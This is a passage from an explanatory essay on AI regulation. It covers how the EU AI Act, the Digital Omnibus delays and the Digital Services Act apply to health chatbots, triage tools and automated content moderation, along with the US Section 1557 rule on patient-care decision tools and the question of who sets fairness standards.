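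Intended purpose also matters for products like ChatGPT Health. The Commission's examples of high-risk triage include a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to emergency mental health services, but not one that tells a person at home to go to hospital. The latter does not send an ambulance or decide who goes first in a queue, so it may well fall outside point 5(d).

ChatGPT Health could still be a medical device. EU law counts software as one if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment, which would also make it high-risk under the AI Act. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But OpenAI had doctors shape how urgently it sends people to a clinician, and a regulator could argue that this gives it a medical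 purpose. Under device law, a product's intended purpose depends on its advertising and instructions as well as its disclaimers.

If the disclaimer holds, a hospital tool that a nurse checks will face stricter rules than a chatbot whose advice nobody checks. One argument for this is that regulating every general chatbot as a medical device could deprive people of useful health information. But the asthma patient in the Mount Sinai test faces the same danger from bad advice whatever purpose the company declares for the chatbot.

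### New dates for the high-risk duties

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as tools for judges | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
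| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. A company that sells an AI arbitration tool to one private arbitration centre in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include most court tools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

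The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national supervisors were late. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The Commission was due to publish its guidelines in February 2026 but published only a draft, in May.

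Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed those demands. The delay lets companies sell tools without the bias checks for another 16 months if they are for courts, and another 12 months if they are triage tools regulated as medical devices.

### Moderation under the Digital Services Act

The DSA has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024, with exceptions for small companies. Suppose the user who quoted a slur to complain about abuse lives in Belgium, and Facebook removes her post. Facebook must tell her which rule she broke and why, and whether it used automation to find the post or make the decision. The explanation must be as specific as reasonably possible. A language model can easily write a specific explanation, but what it writes doesn't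 always match the policy.

She then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely on automation alone. Meta's announcement in March did not specify who decides appeals over single posts, but in the EU a person must be involved. Someone who reported a post that Facebook left up can also complain.

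The DSA does not specify how closely the person must examine the decision. A reviewer who sees the model's verdict and confirms it within seconds might satisfy the wording while adding little. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users submit explanations or evidence with their appeals. Without these, even a careful reviewer would have trouble recognising that a user was quoting a slur.

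Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible rate of error. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by official EU language. The figures Meta gave the press had no such breakdown. The DSA does not require separate figures for dialects, groups of users, or languages such as Arabic, which many Europeans speak but which is not an official EU language.

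Article 15 also does not define an error rate. The invented classifier in the first section, which wrongly removed 19,800 posts and missed 1,000 violations, could produce any of these figures:

| Definition of the error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrongful removals as a share of innocent posts | 2.0% |
| All errors as a share of all posts | 2.1% |
| Removals reversed on appeal, if one wrongful removal in 20 is reversed | 3.4% |
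| Wrongful removals as a share of removals | 69% |

A reader who compares two platforms therefore has to check what each one counted.

Online platforms must also send their explanations for removals to a public database. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million entries from two months and found that platforms detected and decided most cases automatically, though X reported using no automation. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) examined 353 million entries from eight platforms and found many inconsistencies, most of all in X's data. Both studies predate Meta's move to language models. The entries do not include the posts, so they can show how often platforms use automation but not how often it is right.

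The largest platforms must also assess the risks they pose to free expression and other rights every year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Replacing half of all human review with language models would seem to require such an assessment. Under the Omnibus, AI Act checks on AI systems built into these platforms start with these assessments and the DSA's audits.

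### The US rule on patient care tools

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patients, from paper flowcharts to language models. Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension to gender identity but left these duties in place for the other traits.

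Unlike most of the AI Act's high-risk duties, these fall on the organisation that uses the tool, and they already apply. But the duty to search depends on the tool's inputs. The care-management score that underrated Black patients' needs did not use race, but it would have been covered because it used age and sex. A version without those inputs might not have been covered, even with the same racial gap. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that version, but somebody would first have to discover the gap. The rule also does not cover a chatbot that a patient uses at home without a hospital's involvement.

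### Who chooses the standard of fairness

None of these laws sets a ratio between the two kinds of error or chooses between conflicting standards of fairness. The dispute over COMPAS could therefore recur under the AI Act. A developer and an auditor could test the same score for bias by different standards and get different results, and the Act does not specify which result should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

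The Omnibus lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. These now include platforms that moderate posts and hospitals that use triage tools, though the European Union did not require them to check for bias. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. That condition favours identity-swap tests with invented patients, which can miss harm that arises through a patient's dialect or address.

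There is a good case for letting deployers choose the weights. A single European ratio would be wrong for many of them, because the right balance depends on local circumstances. Legislators would also struggle to write one rule for both emergency patients and litigants, because no imperfect score can satisfy every reasonable standard if base rates differ. Hospitals and courts at least know their own cases, and they can change a threshold faster than a parliament can change a law.

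However, deployers have their own interests. A hospital short of beds saves money by tolerating more missed emergencies, and the patients who bear the risk have no say. Many deployers will also never choose a threshold, because they will keep the one the provider set or the default a language model acquired in training. Patients with the same symptoms could then get different care in neighbouring towns without anyone deciding that they should.

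These objections are a better argument for requiring deployers to publish their choice than for imposing a uniform ratio. The local officials who match PSA scores to levels of supervision already do something similar, since their grid shows what each score leads to. A hospital could likewise publish the risk at which its tool recommends urgent care, along with the error rates for women and men at that threshold. Patients and regulators could then work out how much worse the hospital considers a missed emergency than a needless urgent rating, and dispute that ratio.
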